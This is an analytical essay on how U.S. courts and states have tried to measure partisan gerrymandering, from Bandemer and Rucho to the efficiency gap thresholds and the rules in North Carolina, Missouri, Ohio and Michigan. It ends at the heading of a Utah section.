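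The Democrats lost. Six of the nine justices agreed that courts could decide such a claim, but no five agreed on how. Four wanted proof that the mapmakers had meant to discriminate and that the map would "consistently degrade" a group's influence on the political process as a whole. As the U.S. Supreme Court summarized their view, a single election couldn't prove such an effect. Two others would have asked whether the mapmakers had distorted district boundaries deliberately and arbitrarily. The remaining three, led by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, thought judges had no standard to apply. O'Connor warned that nobody could have any confidence in the findings judges would end up making about future elections.

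Nobody had invented the efficiency gap yet, but its shortcut formula gives 7 + 3.8, or about 11% in the Republicans' favor. (This is approximate, partly because some Indiana districts elected two or three members.) That is well over the 8% threshold that Stephanopoulos and McGhee later proposed for state houses. Yet Democrats gained seats in 1986, tied in 1988 and took control of the chamber in 1990. The map didn't keep them out of power for the whole decade, so the four justices had some reason to want results from more than one election.

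Their standard proved almost impossible to meet. Stephanopoulos and McGhee counted roughly fifty losses and no wins for plaintiffs over the next three decades.

### What Justice Kennedy asked for

In *Vieth v. Jubelirer* (2004), Democrats challenged Pennsylvania's congressional map. Justice Antonin Scalia and three colleagues wanted to overrule *Bandemer* and stop hearing partisan gerrymandering cases. They considered several verbal tests, based on phrases such as "predominant intent" and "unjustified entrenchment", and found none precise enough. The four dissenters proposed different tests in three opinions. Justice John Paul Stevens would have struck down a bizarrely shaped district that only partisan ambition could explain, while Justice Stephen Breyer focused on parties that entrenched themselves in power without justification.

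That left Justice Anthony Kennedy, who voted to dismiss the case but wrote that judges might yet find "a limited and precise rationale" for intervening. He said any standard would have to be clear, manageable and politically neutral. He rejected the plaintiffs' principle, that a majority of voters should be able to elect a majority of the delegation, because he found no legal authority for it. He suggested that history or new technology might one day supply a better standard. For the next fourteen years, anyone who proposed a test was mainly trying to persuade him.

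The next attempt came from Texas, where Republicans had replaced the congressional map mid-decade, in 2003. In *League of United Latin American Citizens v. Perry* (*LULAC*, 2006), a group of political scientists suggested a test based on partisan bias. Kennedy objected that simulating a tied election requires guessing where the voters who switch parties live, and he was wary of striking down a map because of unfair results in an election that had never taken place. He also objected that the measure didn't establish how much partisan dominance was too much, and he thought asymmetry alone was not a reliable sign of a constitutional violation. But he did not discount the measure's usefulness altogether, and several other justices were more enthusiastic. Stevens suggested treating any deviation from symmetry above 10% as unlawful unless the state could justify it.

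The Texas map also shows how much the choice of measure would have mattered. The U.S. Supreme Court reported that Republicans won 21 of the 32 seats in 2004, and 58% of the vote in statewide races against the Democrats' 41%. If those votes stand in for votes for Congress, the efficiency gap is 15.6 − 17.2, or −1.6%, a trivial advantage for Democrats. Stephanopoulos and McGhee's list of congressional maps from the 2000s with an average gap of at least two seats includes the Texas map that Republicans replaced in 2003 but not the new one. Stevens, relying on symmetry, would have held that the new map was a gerrymander.

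### A measure built to answer him

Stephanopoulos and McGhee answered each of Kennedy's objections. The efficiency gap uses votes as people actually cast them, so nobody has to guess where voters who might switch parties live. A court would calculate it only after an election, so the unfair result would have already happened. The threshold would come from past elections. Exceeding it would create only a presumption, so asymmetry alone would not decide the case.

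McGhee (2017), in *Brief of Eric McGhee as Amicus Curiae in Support of Neither Party*, added the historical guidance that Kennedy had hoped for. The political scientist Simon Jackman had plotted state legislative election results since 1972 and found that they clustered around the line on which the efficiency gap is zero. So the factor of two, which critics had called arbitrary, was roughly the bonus that American elections already gave winners. This answers the critics well, but it is weaker support for treating the usual bonus as fair, since legislators drew many of those maps to favor their own party.

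A harder problem was that two of the demands on a test conflicted. The justices in *Bandemer* had wanted evidence that a disadvantage would last, but Kennedy in *LULAC* did not want to rely on hypothetical elections. A gap from one real election meets Kennedy's demand but can't prove that the disadvantage will last. Proving that before the decade is over requires considering elections that haven't happened.

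Stephanopoulos and McGhee therefore added sensitivity testing. An analyst would shift the results in both directions, by up to 7.5 points for Congress and 5.5 for state houses, and recalculate the gap each time. The presumption against the map would apply only if the gap never reached zero. The test still relied on hypothetical elections, and they acknowledged that it resembled the method behind partisan bias. But the shifts were usually smaller, they served only to check whether the gap would last, and a litigant could replace uniform swing with a more realistic assumption.

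### Where two seats and 8% came from

Stephanopoulos and McGhee chose the thresholds by calculating the efficiency gap for congressional and state house elections from 1972 to 2012 and looking for a level that few maps had reached.

| Possible threshold | Past maps at or above it | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, two seats | worst 14% | about 1.5 standard deviations |
| State houses, 8% | worst 12% | about 1.5 standard deviations |
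| State houses, 10% (rejected) | worst 5% | about 1.9 standard deviations |

They rejected a 10% threshold for state houses. It would have matched the deviation in district populations that the Court presumptively allows in state legislatures, but they decided that the match was a coincidence and not a good enough reason to be more lenient with state houses than with Congress. They also rejected a threshold of zero, because almost every map ever enacted would have failed it and the justices had said repeatedly that some partisanship was lawful.

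A threshold chosen this way identifies rare maps, which aren't necessarily wrong. There would still be a worst eighth even if every state adopted neutral maps. If every state gerrymandered more, the worst eighth would start at a higher gap, and a court that updated the threshold would allow maps it had once rejected. This is a realistic worry because the average state house gap grew from 4.8% in the 1970s and 1980s to 6.1% in 2012.

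Stephanopoulos and McGhee mention a second, arguably better derivation in a footnote. They asked how large a gap had to be in a map's first election for there to be only a 10% chance that the map would favor the other party later in the decade. They got about the same two thresholds. A threshold chosen this way limits how often a court would condemn a map whose advantage later reverses, though somebody still has to decide that 10% is an acceptable rate.

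Requiring durability also meant missing some gerrymanders. Seven congressional maps had gaps of at least two seats in 2012, all favoring Republicans, but sensitivity testing cleared the maps in Michigan, North Carolina and Texas. Democrats had won only 4 of North Carolina's 13 seats with 51% of the vote. Among the fourteen state house maps with gaps of at least 8%, the testing cleared only Florida's.

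### Wisconsin's map and the wrong kind of injury

One of the other thirteen was Wisconsin's. In 2012, Republicans won 60 of the 99 seats in the State Assembly with 48.6% of the two-party vote, and in 2014 they won 63 with 52%. The shortcut formula gives efficiency gaps of 13.4% and 9.6%. Jackman, who testified for the Democratic voters challenging the map, reported 13% and 10%. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gill v. Whitford* (2018), the plaintiffs suggested that a gap between 7% and 10% should trigger closer scrutiny, but did not commit to a figure.

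Jackman had examined 786 state house elections under 206 maps. According to *Expert*, a Wisconsin Public Radio report from the trial, only four of those maps had favored Republicans more strongly than Wisconsin's. Jackman testified that it would take a "political earthquake" for Democrats to overcome the advantage, and his sensitivity tests indicated that it would very probably last the decade. The state's experts replied that efficiency gaps alone were unreliable evidence of a lasting advantage, and that Wisconsin's Democrats were at a disadvantage anyway because they clustered in large cities. But the consultant who had helped Republicans design the map had also projected that they would keep their majority under any likely scenario, and that Democrats would need 54% of the vote to win control.

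Jackman also examined errors in the measure itself. Experts use different methods to estimate the missing votes in uncontested races, but in a report for a North Carolina case, Jackman found a 98% correlation between efficiency gaps calculated with different methods. McGhee noted that a forecast of the gap for that state's new map, made before anyone had voted under it, was accurate to within a percentage point for an election like 2016's. One successful forecast is limited evidence, but it suggests that the calculations were not the main difficulty.

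A panel of three federal judges struck down the Wisconsin map in 2016 by two votes to one. The majority accepted that geography gave Republicans a modest natural advantage, but found it too small to explain the results.

The Supreme Court set that decision aside in 2018 because the plaintiffs had not shown standing, the rule that people who sue must show an injury of their own. It did not rule on whether the map was lawful, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Court did not need to doubt the plaintiffs' math. The lead plaintiff, William Whitford, lived in a Madison district that was 81.9% Democratic under the challenged map and would have been 82% Democratic under the plaintiffs' alternative, so the gerrymander had not affected the weight of his vote. Another plaintiff, Mary Lynne Donohue, said that mapmakers had cracked the Democrats in her district in Sheboygan. The efficiency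 gap is a single number for the whole state, so it cannot distinguish Donohue's situation from Whitford's.

Stephanopoulos and McGhee had designed a measure of how a map treats parties, but the Court said that the plaintiffs had to prove harm to individual voters, so a more precise version of the measure would not have helped. Justice Elena Kagan, in a separate opinion joined by three colleagues, agreed that these plaintiffs had not shown standing but explained how they might. They could prove that they lived in packed or cracked districts, for instance by drawing alternative maps that treated them better, and then use statewide evidence for the rest of the case. She also suggested a different claim, that gerrymandering violates the First Amendment by weakening a party's ability to organize. That claim would be statewide throughout, including for standing.

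### Rucho: two maps that nobody defended as fair

Kennedy retired that summer, and a year later the Court settled the question in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), which covered two congressional maps. North Carolina's Republicans had told their mapmaker to produce ten Republican seats and three Democratic ones. One of the redistricting committee's leaders said he wasn't aiming for eleven because he did not think it was possible. Republicans won ten seats in 2016 with 53% of the vote. In Maryland, Democrats had set out to take one more seat from Republicans. They moved about 360,000 voters out of the Sixth District and 350,000 in, although equalizing the population required removing only about 10,000 people. They then won seven of the eight seats in each of the next four elections, never with more than 65% of the vote.

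Roberts, writing for a five-justice majority, called both maps "highly partisan, by any measure". But one of them might have passed an efficiency gap test with a two-seat threshold. North Carolina's 2016 result gives a gap of 20.9%, or 2.7 seats. In Maryland, winning seven of the eight seats with 65% of the vote gives a gap of only 7.5%, or 0.6 of a seat. A threshold measured in seats is lenient toward small delegations. The Maryland plaintiffs also relied on what had happened to one district.

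Kagan's dissent defended a test that lower courts had been using. Plaintiffs had to prove that officials' main purpose was to entrench their party and that the map substantially diluted their opponents' votes. The state could then offer a legitimate explanation. Her dissent did not rest on the efficiency gap either, and she mentioned measures of asymmetry in a footnote, as further evidence on which the North Carolina court had relied. To prove dilution in North Carolina, the plaintiffs used ensembles. One expert drew 3,000 maps with the state's own criteria, leaving out partisan advantage, and applied the same election data as the Republicans' mapmaker. All 3,000 would have produced at least one more Democratic seat than the enacted map, and 77% would have produced three or four more. A second expert drew 24,518 maps with more generic criteria, such as compactness. Over 99% would have produced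 at least one more Democratic seat, and over 70% would have produced two or three more.

### Whose idea of fairness

The majority's first reason for refusing was that nobody had agreed on what a fair map is. Roberts wrote that fairness might mean having many competitive districts, but then a narrow statewide lead could give one party nearly every seat. It might mean giving each party a suitable number of safe seats, but that requires deliberate packing and cracking, and leaves some voters in districts reserved for the other party. Or it might mean following traditional criteria, some of which protect incumbents and so preserve the existing partisan balance. He wrote that choosing among these is a political decision on which the Constitution provides no guidance.

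Kagan replied that the lower courts had chosen none of them and had instead asked how far a map departed from what the state would probably have drawn under its own rules if its politicians had not been seeking partisan gain. She compared Maryland with Massachusetts, where Republicans also receive about 35% of the vote. Republicans are spread across Massachusetts, so maps that follow ordinary criteria consistently give Democrats every seat. In Maryland they are concentrated in two areas, where such maps would give them seats. A judge who believed in proportional representation would object to the results in both states, while a judge using Kagan's baseline would object only in Maryland.

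Roberts thought it made no sense for the meaning of the federal Constitution to depend on criteria supplied by the gerrymanderers. The same map might be lawful or unlawful depending on what the mapmakers said they were trying to do. Kagan considered the variation a virtue because it kept judges' own preferences out of the analysis. The choice of criteria hardly mattered in North Carolina, where the two experts used different criteria and reached nearly the same result. Roberts's objection would be stronger in a closer case, or against a legislature that had learned to test its criteria on an ensemble of simulated maps while writing them, since it could then game the baseline just as mapmakers can game a score.

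Kagan narrowed the question. She accepted that a map free of partisan manipulation might still be unfair by any number of measures, but said the plaintiffs were objecting only to the manipulation. Far more people can agree that officials should not rig a map than can agree on what an ideal map looks like. The majority rejected even this narrower argument, holding that legislators may lawfully seek partisan advantage and that a lawful purpose does not become unlawful by being the main one. Courts would therefore still have to decide how much gerrymandering to allow.

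### "How much is too much?"

Roberts asked whether a map 20% away from the median map would be acceptable, or 40%, or 60%, and why. Kagan answered that "this much is too much" because the enacted North Carolina map was more skewed than any of the 3,000 alternatives. Roberts replied that she was not even trying to state a rule.

He was right that her sentence decides a case without setting a threshold, but that doesn't mean a court needs one before it can decide anything. If an enacted map had come from the same neutral process as the 3,000 maps, the chance of its being the most extreme would be at most 1 in 3,001, and a map that extreme would fail under any plausible threshold. Stephanopoulos and McGhee had suggested a similar approach for the efficiency gap in 2015. Judges could strike down the worst maps, uphold the mildest, and leave the line between them vague until they had more experience.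 They pointed out that the Court had developed its limit on unequal district populations this way.

Roberts's percentages also somewhat misdescribe the method. In a post on the Election Law Blog, Duchin warned that parts of Kagan's opinion could be read as treating the median map as the ideal. She argued that ensembles work best when used to rule out extreme maps, without choosing among the many that remain. On that view, it isn't clear what "20% away from the median" would mean, because the analyst measures how unusual a map is, and a map some way from the median may be ordinary.

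Kagan also noted that judges, in antitrust law for example, constantly decide whether a harm or a risk is "substantial" without defining the word as a percentage. Roberts answered that judges in those areas can rely on a statute or centuries of earlier decisions for the word's meaning, but have no such guide to what counts as a substantial departure from a median map.

In *Vieth*, four justices rejected verbal tests as too vague to separate lawful maps from unlawful ones. Stephanopoulos and McGhee responded with numbers, and at the 2017 hearing in the Wisconsin case Roberts called that kind of evidence "sociological gobbledygook". In *Rucho*, he faulted Kagan for not giving a number, while saying that the Constitution offered no way to choose between 25% and 75%. On that reasoning, reformers could not propose an acceptable test, because any verbal test would be too vague and any numerical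 one arbitrary. The majority can consistently reply that any test needs a source in law and that neither kind had one. But the Constitution doesn't mention a 10% limit on differences in district population either.

### Forecasts that failed

Roberts's third objection was that predictions about elections are unreliable, and he took his examples from the Court's own cases. Indiana's Democrats won control of the state House within a few years of losing *Bandemer*. Pennsylvania's Democrats went from 7 of the state's 19 congressional seats to 11 two years after losing *Vieth*. Voters care about candidates, campaigns and national events, and many split their tickets. Roberts wrote that judges would "have to beat the point spread" under the North Carolina court's test, because they would have to predict whether representatives would feel safe enough to ignore the other party's supporters, as well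 as who would win.

A test that relied on a single election would repeat these failures, but they are weaker evidence against the methods the Court was asked to accept, which were partly designed to prevent such mistakes. Kagan pointed out that mapmakers use the same kind of data and seem to trust it. Maryland's Democrats had planned for seven seats and won seven in four straight elections, including 2014, a good year for Republicans nationally. Wisconsin Republicans kept their Assembly majority in every election under the map that Jackman had analyzed, through 2020.

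The objection also applies more to forecasts, such as sensitivity tests and the North Carolina court's finding that the advantage would persist, than to ensembles. An ensemble mostly compares maps using votes already cast, and its main result, that neutral rules would very rarely have produced the enacted map, doesn't depend on the next election. A map that ranks as extreme with one set of votes can look less extreme with another, but analysts can check for this by using several past elections.

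### Who gets to decide

The remaining reason concerned the role of judges. The Constitution gives state legislatures the power to regulate congressional elections and lets Congress override them. Roberts argued that if courts took on these claims, unelected judges would be reallocating power between the two parties after every census, and that they would need especially clear standards to do so.

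This reason probably mattered more than the other three. Courts decide uncertain questions of degree all the time, and they rely on experts' forecasts in other fields. The majority asked for unusual clarity here because it thought that mistakes, or even the appearance of taking sides, would be unusually damaging. But an agency that a legislature has told to set a limit already has the authority to do so, and it has no reason to refuse just because choosing a number involves judgment.

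Roberts said that Congress could act instead, and that states could create commissions or pass rules for their own courts to apply, as Florida had. Kagan replied that politicians who benefit from gerrymandering are unlikely to end it, and that fewer than half the states let voters put such a measure on the ballot. She also asked what state judges knew that federal judges did not. Florida's rule simply bars anyone from drawing a map with the intent to favor or disfavor a party or an incumbent, which is no more precise than the test she was defending. Roberts answered that Florida's voters had at least adopted a rule. They differed more over who had authorized judges to set a limit than over how precise the limit was.

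### After Rucho

The Court ordered the lower courts to dismiss both cases, and challenges to partisan gerrymandering moved to the states. Federal law does not stop states from redrawing their congressional maps mid-decade, and several did so in 2025. Texas Republicans, urged on by President Trump, passed a map designed to win them up to five more seats. California Democrats responded with a map designed to win them five, and in November voters approved it to replace the one drawn by the state's independent commission. Republicans in Missouri and North Carolina each sought one more seat, and the North Carolina senator leading the effort openly said that gaining the seat was the purpose. Virginia Democrats and Florida Republicans took up redistricting plans in 2026.

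Kagan had predicted in 2019 that officials would stop announcing such motives if courts could hold the motives against them. After *Rucho*, federal courts could not, so opponents of the new maps had to argue about race instead. A lower court found that Texas had probably sorted voters by race, but in December 2025 the Supreme Court let the state use its map in the 2026 elections, and early in 2026 it let California use its new map too. Justice Samuel Alito, agreeing with the Texas decision, wrote that the motive for both maps was plainly partisan advantage, which now counted in the states' favor in federal court.

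## States that wrote numbers into their rules: North Carolina, Missouri, Ohio and Michigan

Voters in Ohio, Missouri and Michigan had already adopted, in 2015 and 2018, the kind of rules that Roberts pointed to in *Rucho*. In North Carolina, judges set the numbers in 2022.

### North Carolina: 1% and 7%

North Carolina's Republican legislature enacted three new maps in November 2021. A panel of three trial judges found that all three were extreme outliers, drawn deliberately to favor Republicans. One expert generated 80,000 neutral congressional maps, and none packed as many Democrats into the three most Democratic districts as the enacted map did. The judges dismissed the case anyway because they considered the question political. On February 4, 2022, the state supreme court reversed their decision, 4–3.

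The Supreme Court of North Carolina issued its full opinion in *Harper v. Hall* (2022) ten days later. The majority held that the state constitution gives voters of all parties a "substantially equal opportunity to translate votes into seats". Under this standard, known as partisan symmetry, the voters of a party with 59% of the vote must have about the same chance of electing a majority or supermajority as the other party's voters would have with 59%. The standard doesn't entitle either party to 59% of the seats. The court also treated the violation as statewide, which avoided the mismatch between a statewide measure and an individual's injury that had defeated the Wisconsin case.

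The majority suggested two numerical limits, though it declined to set "precise mathematical thresholds". Absent other evidence, a map could be presumed lawful if its mean-median difference was 1% or less, or if its efficiency gap was 7% or less. Challengers to a map outside these limits still had to prove that it made electing a majority systematically harder for one party's voters. If they did, the state had to justify the map by a compelling interest, such as keeping counties whole. Partisan advantage did not count as a compelling interest.

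Neither number had a strong basis. The 1% was the average for North Carolina's own congressional maps from 1972 to 2016, some of which legislators had drawn to favor their party. The 7% came from the Wisconsin trial court, which had accepted evidence that a larger gap in a map's first election would last for the map's lifetime. That evidence is a reason to suspect maps above 7%, but it doesn't show that maps below 7% are fair, and the North Carolina court used the figure to protect those maps. The North Carolina court also mislabeled the efficiency gap as a measure of partisan symmetry, though in a state so evenly divided this usually doesn't change the verdict.

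The court mentioned other possible standards, including one proposed by the legislature's expert. Under his proposal, a map would be presumed lawful if its partisan bias fell within the middle 50% of an ensemble of neutral maps, so half of all neutral maps would not have received that presumption.

### Adjusting the maps until they passed

The legislature had until February 18 to submit new maps. For most of that time it had no numerical targets, because the North Carolina Supreme Court's February 4 order in *Harper v. Hall* listed several kinds of analysis but no scores. Chief Justice Paul Newby objected in dissent that the order didn't mention "which data or methods are acceptable or what results would be satisfactory".

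Legislators then used the opinion's numbers as targets. They loaded results from twelve statewide elections into Maptitude, a commercial program, and adjusted each map until it was within both limits. The trial judges then appointed three retired judges as special masters to review the maps, and the special masters hired four academic advisers, including McGhee, who had devised the efficiency gap. Newby collected the resulting scores in his dissent from the Supreme Court of North Carolina's second *Harper v. Hall* opinion, issued in December 2022. Each cell gives the efficiency gap first and the mean-median difference second, in percent.

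| Who calculated | State House | State Senate | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | 0.84 / 0.70 | 3.97 / 0.65 | 5.29 / 0.61 |
| Bernard Grofman (adviser) | 2.72 / 0.89 | 4.24 / 0.77 | 6.37 / 0.66 |
| Eric McGhee (adviser) | 3.0 / 1.4 | 4.8 / 2.2 | 6.4 / 1.1 |
| Samuel Wang (adviser) | 3.1 / 0.9 | 2.2 / 0.8 | 7.4 / 0.7 or 6.8 / 1.2 |
| Tyler Jarvis (adviser) | 2.7 / 1.5 | 4.0 / 1.4 | 8.8 / 0.9 |
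| Jonathan Mattingly (plaintiffs) | 3.23 / 1.45 | 4.07 / 1.3 | 7.31 / 1.01 |

Everyone scored the same three maps with the same two measures, but their efficiency gaps for the congressional map ranged from 5.29% to 8.8%, with some below the limit and some above it. The court had asked only for "a representative sample of past elections". Jarvis used eleven statewide elections, nine of which were also among the legislature's twelve. Wang used ten and also made a composite of races for president, senator, governor and attorney general, so he has two scores for the congressional map. McGhee used a program that predicts future elections, and ran it with and without incumbents. The legislature took its twelve elections from Mattingly's earlier work in the same case. The congressional map passed comfortably with those elections, but narrowly failed both tests with Mattingly's newer set of sixteen.

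Grofman's scores put the congressional map under both limits, and he still called it a pro-Republican gerrymander because his other indicators all pointed the same way. He thought the mapmakers had apparently tried to "just narrowly" pass a supposed threshold. The legislature's own account of its method makes that hard to doubt. (It had also understood the ruling as an instruction to create more Democratic districts, which it did.)

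### How the judges used the scores

The special masters recommended accepting the two legislative maps and rejecting the congressional one, and the trial judges agreed. For the 2022 election, the judges substituted a congressional map that the special masters had developed with Grofman, who estimated its efficiency gap at 0.63%. Democrats then won half of the 14 seats with 47% of the vote. The shortcut formula gives a gap of about 6% in their favor, which is within the limit but far from Grofman's estimate.

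In December, the four justices in the majority agreed with the trial judges about the House and congressional maps but rejected the Senate map. They now wrote that "constitutional compliance has no magic number" and that the scores were only datapoints that could be manipulated. They relied mainly on other evidence to distinguish the two legislative maps. The House map had passed the House by 115 votes to 5, and McGhee thought it might be difficult to improve on. The Senate map had passed on party lines, and alternative plans often had less than half its Republican advantage. McGhee estimated that Republicans would win 27 or 28 of the 50 Senate seats in a tied election.

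Newby asked why an average mean-median difference of 1.27% counted in favor of the House map while 1.29% counted against the Senate map. His comparison is slightly off, because the majority's 1.27% appears to leave out Grofman, and the House average with all four advisers is 1.17%. But both maps were still over 1%, so his question was fair. Newby was also right that the majority had misreported the evidence. It wrote that only Wang had put the Senate map under 1%, but Grofman had too. It also wrote that no adviser had put the congressional map under both limits, but Grofman's scores did.

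The averages for the congressional map are even less helpful, because they depend on whose scores are included. Newby included experts for both sides and calculated an average efficiency gap of 6.91%, which is inside the limit, but the average for the court's four advisers alone is about 7.2%, which is outside it. The February opinion did not specify whose scores to average, or whether to average them at all.

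The December ruling can be reconciled with the February one, which allowed a presumption only "absent other evidence". But the legislature could not have told from the numbers that its Senate map would fail.

### A new majority

Republicans had won two of the Democrats' seats on the Supreme Court of North Carolina that November, turning a 4–3 Democratic majority into a 5–2 Republican one. The December opinion came out after the election but before the new justices took office. The new court soon granted a rehearing, and the following April *Harper v. Hall* (2023) overruled the first decision and withdrew the December one. No justice who took part in both rounds changed sides.

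Newby, now writing for the majority, gave three main reasons. First, the state constitution assigns redistricting to the legislature, and its explicit limits on that power don't mention partisanship. Second, no manageable standard existed, since nine current and former judges had tried to apply the old one and, according to the earlier majority, all got it wrong. Third, choosing a standard meant making policy, which is the legislature's job.

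The second reason is overstated, because the earlier majority had disagreed with the trial judges about only one of the three maps. But that majority had named measures and thresholds without saying which elections to use, whose calculation should prevail, or what evidence could outweigh a passing score. Although a more careful opinion could have fixed this defect, it would probably have been overruled too, because Newby's other two reasons apply to any standard that judges devise, however precise. The legislature drew new maps later in 2023, and in 2024 Republicans won 10 of the 14 congressional seats.

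### Missouri: from zero to 15%

Missouri's rule was clearer than North Carolina's, and voters had approved it. The 2018 constitutional amendment, known as Clean Missouri, gave a nonpartisan demographer the job of drawing state legislative maps. The demographer would average the parties' votes from the previous three elections for president, senator and governor, which settled the choice of elections that experts had argued over in North Carolina. The Southeast Missourian's *Missouri voters dump never used redistricting reforms* says the amendment made Missouri the first state to use a specific formula. The difference between the parties' wasted votes had to be "as close to 0% as practicable".

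The demographer also had to promote competitiveness, and Campisi and colleagues noticed that the two instructions conflict. A zero gap requires a party's share of seats to change twice as fast as its share of votes, but in competitive districts it changes much faster than that. If a party leads by 51 to 49 in every district, it wins all the seats and the gap is 48% in its favor. If two voters in every hundred then switch to the other party, it loses every seat and the gap is 48% against it.

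No demographer ever had to handle this. In 2020, before anyone had drawn a map under the old amendment, state lawmakers put a new one on the ballot. With nearly all precincts counted, it led 51% to 49%, according to Call Newspapers' *Voters repeal Clean Missouri redistricting plan they enacted in 2018*. It abolished the demographer's role and returned the work to bipartisan commissions appointed by the governor. The Brennan Center's *How Amendment 3 Would Undo Missouri Redistricting Reforms* notes that it also made partisan fairness the lowest priority for mapmakers. The new limit was an efficiency gap of 15%, according to Ballotpedia's *Missouri Lobbying, Campaign Finance, and Redistricting Amendment (2020)*.

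The shortcut formula shows how much a limit of 15% permits if turnout is equal.

| Party's share of the vote | Seats with a gap of zero | Most seats allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 40% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 51% | 52% | 67% |
| 55% | 60% | 75% |

Even Wisconsin's 2012 map would have passed the test. A party could lose the popular vote by ten points and keep a comfortable majority, or win two-thirds of the seats with 51% of the vote.

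A looser limit makes some sense in Missouri, where Democrats are concentrated in St. Louis and Kansas City. Compact districts will tend to waste more of their votes, and a demographer aiming for a gap of zero might have had to run long districts from the cities into the countryside. An ensemble could have estimated how large a gap Missouri's geography produces. A flat 15% limit allows for the geography but also leaves room for a good deal of deliberate gerrymandering. The limit covers only state legislative maps, so it did not apply to the congressional map that Missouri Republicans redrew in 2025.

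### Ohio: counting nearly tied districts

Ohio's voters chose a different ideal, proportionality. An amendment they approved in 2015 requires a commission of politicians to try to draw state legislative maps in which the share of districts favoring each party closely matches that party's share of the statewide vote over the previous ten years. The amendment doesn't state a percentage, but one can be calculated from the results of statewide races, in which Republicans had averaged about 54% of the vote and Democrats about 46%.

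An efficiency gap of zero would have required Republicans to win 58% of Ohio's seats, rather than their proportional share of 54%. A perfectly proportional map therefore has an efficiency gap of 4% in the Democrats' favor.

The commission had five Republican members and two Democrats. Its Republicans first argued that their party had won 13 of the last 16 statewide races, or 81%, so voters' preference for Republicans lay between 54% and 81%. In January 2022 the Ohio Supreme Court rejected this argument by four votes to three and ordered a new plan. It also rejected the argument that the proportionality rule was only aspirational. The commission's next two plans came closer to the target ratio, as the figures for the 99-seat state House show.

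| Plan | Republican-leaning | Democratic-leaning | Nearly tied districts counted as Democratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 62 | 37 | – |
| January 2022 | 57 | 42 | 12 (Democrats at 50–51%) |
| February 2022 | 54 | 45 | 19 (Democrats at 50–52%) |

The third plan matched the target almost exactly, with 54.5% of the districts leaning Republican. But in 19 of the districts counted as Democratic, the Democrats' average lead was under four points, while no Republican-leaning district was that close. Democrats would lose many seats if voters shifted slightly toward Republicans, and would gain few or none from an equally small shift the other way.

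The amendment's text gave the commission a decent argument, since a district where Democrats average 50.5% does favor Democrats and the amendment sets no minimum margin. The court ruled in February that the commission must either leave competitive districts out of the count or divide them between the parties in proportion to their statewide vote. Under the first method, 54 of the remaining 80 districts in the third plan are Republican, or 67.5%. The second method gives Republicans about 10 of the 19 close districts, for a total of 64. In March the court rejected that plan too, objecting that the close districts were distributed too one-sidedly.

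The court rejected the commission's submissions five times, but the constitution did not let it order a map that the commission hadn't approved. With the primaries overdue, a panel of federal judges ordered the state to use the third plan for 2022. Democrats won 32 of the 99 House seats and Republicans 67, although the commission had counted 45 districts as Democratic. It was a very good year for Ohio Republicans, so the result exaggerates the flaw in the commission's count, but the court's method of dividing the close districts between the parties came much closer to the actual result.

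Chief Justice Maureen O'Connor, a Republican who had joined the court's three Democrats, retired at the end of 2022 because of an age limit. In 2023 the commission unanimously adopted new maps on which well over 54% of the districts leaned Republican. The reconstituted court dismissed the challenges, although the proportionality rule had not changed.

### Michigan: measures without a threshold

In 2018, Michigan voters passed an amendment that moved map-drawing from politicians to a commission of 13 citizens. It forbids maps that give a party a disproportionate advantage, as determined by "accepted measures of partisan fairness", but does not specify which measures qualify or who must accept them.

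In *Some Mathematical Measures for Determining if a Redistricting Plan Disproportionally Advantages a Political Party*, the commission's consultant, Lisa Handley, recommended three measures: lopsided margins (called lopsided means earlier), the mean-median difference and the efficiency gap. She chose them because they were easy to understand and to calculate in a spreadsheet, they showed both the direction and the size of an advantage, and programmers could add them to the commission's mapping software. Courts had also accepted them as useful evidence. She advised using all three because they measure different aspects of fairness.

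In Handley's worked example, the electorate is nearly tied, but Party A wins only three of ten districts with 50.7% of the vote. The efficiency gap is 21.3% in Party B's favor, the mean-median difference is 4.2 points, and Party A's average winning share is 8.7 points higher than Party B's. All three measures agree, as they should for a map this blatant in a tied state, so the example can't prepare commissioners for a conflict between them. Handley also wrote that both parties would waste the same number of votes on a perfectly symmetric map, which isn't generally true, as map 1 in the four-district example showed.

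Handley's evidence that courts had accepted the measures was also weaker than it looked. Most of the decisions she listed came from federal courts, and *Rucho* had left them without effect. She said the grounds for that ruling were unrelated to the measures, although Roberts had based it partly on the lack of any agreed idea of fairness. The courts had also weighed the measures alongside other evidence, so their acceptance didn't supply a threshold, and Handley didn't propose one. She doubted that a test of statistical significance was relevant, because it mattered mainly for proving intent, and a citizens' commission could draw a biased map unintentionally.

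The maps scored well in the 2022 election. Democrats won 56 of 110 state House seats, 20 of 38 state Senate seats and 7 of 13 congressional seats, each with roughly 51% of the two-party vote. By the shortcut formula, all three efficiency gaps are within about two points of zero. Before the election, some groups had sued because they thought the state House map too favorable to Republicans, but the state supreme court dismissed their case. In 2023, federal judges struck down 13 legislative districts around Detroit because the commission had sorted voters by race, and the commission had to redraw them.

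### Who chose the number, and whether it held

| Rule | Who chose the number | Whom it bound | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, 1% and 7% | Four justices | The legislature aimed for it; the justices did not consider themselves bound | 14 months |
| Missouri, near zero | Voters, by initiative | Nobody, since no map was drawn under it | Two years |
| Missouri, 15% | Legislators, with voters' approval | Only mapmakers who wanted an extreme map | In force for the maps drawn after 2020 |
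| Ohio, about 54 to 46 | Voters chose the rule, past elections the ratio | The commission, but the court couldn't impose a map | Rule still in place, not enforced since 2022 |
| Michigan, no number | Nobody | The commission had to use measures but had no score to reach | Still in place |

Roberts had suggested in *Rucho* that it mattered who had authorized a rule. Missouri's first rule fits that view poorly, since it had the voters' approval and a precise formula but didn't last long enough to produce a map. Voters had also approved Ohio's rule, and for a year a court was determined to enforce it. In both states, and in North Carolina, the politicians whose power the rule limited could outlast it by asking the voters again, letting election deadlines pass, or waiting for the court's membership to change, and a better formula would not have stopped them.

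Michigan's commissioners had no seats of their own to protect, so they had less reason to look for a map that barely passed. That may explain why a rule without a threshold worked tolerably well there, or an even map may just be easier to draw in Michigan. The same vague wording would offer much less protection in a state where the legislature draws the maps and decides which measures count as accepted. The Utah legislature tried something close to this in 2025, when it wrote its preferred test into a statute.

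## Utah, 2018 to 2026: a legislature picks the test and a judge rejects it

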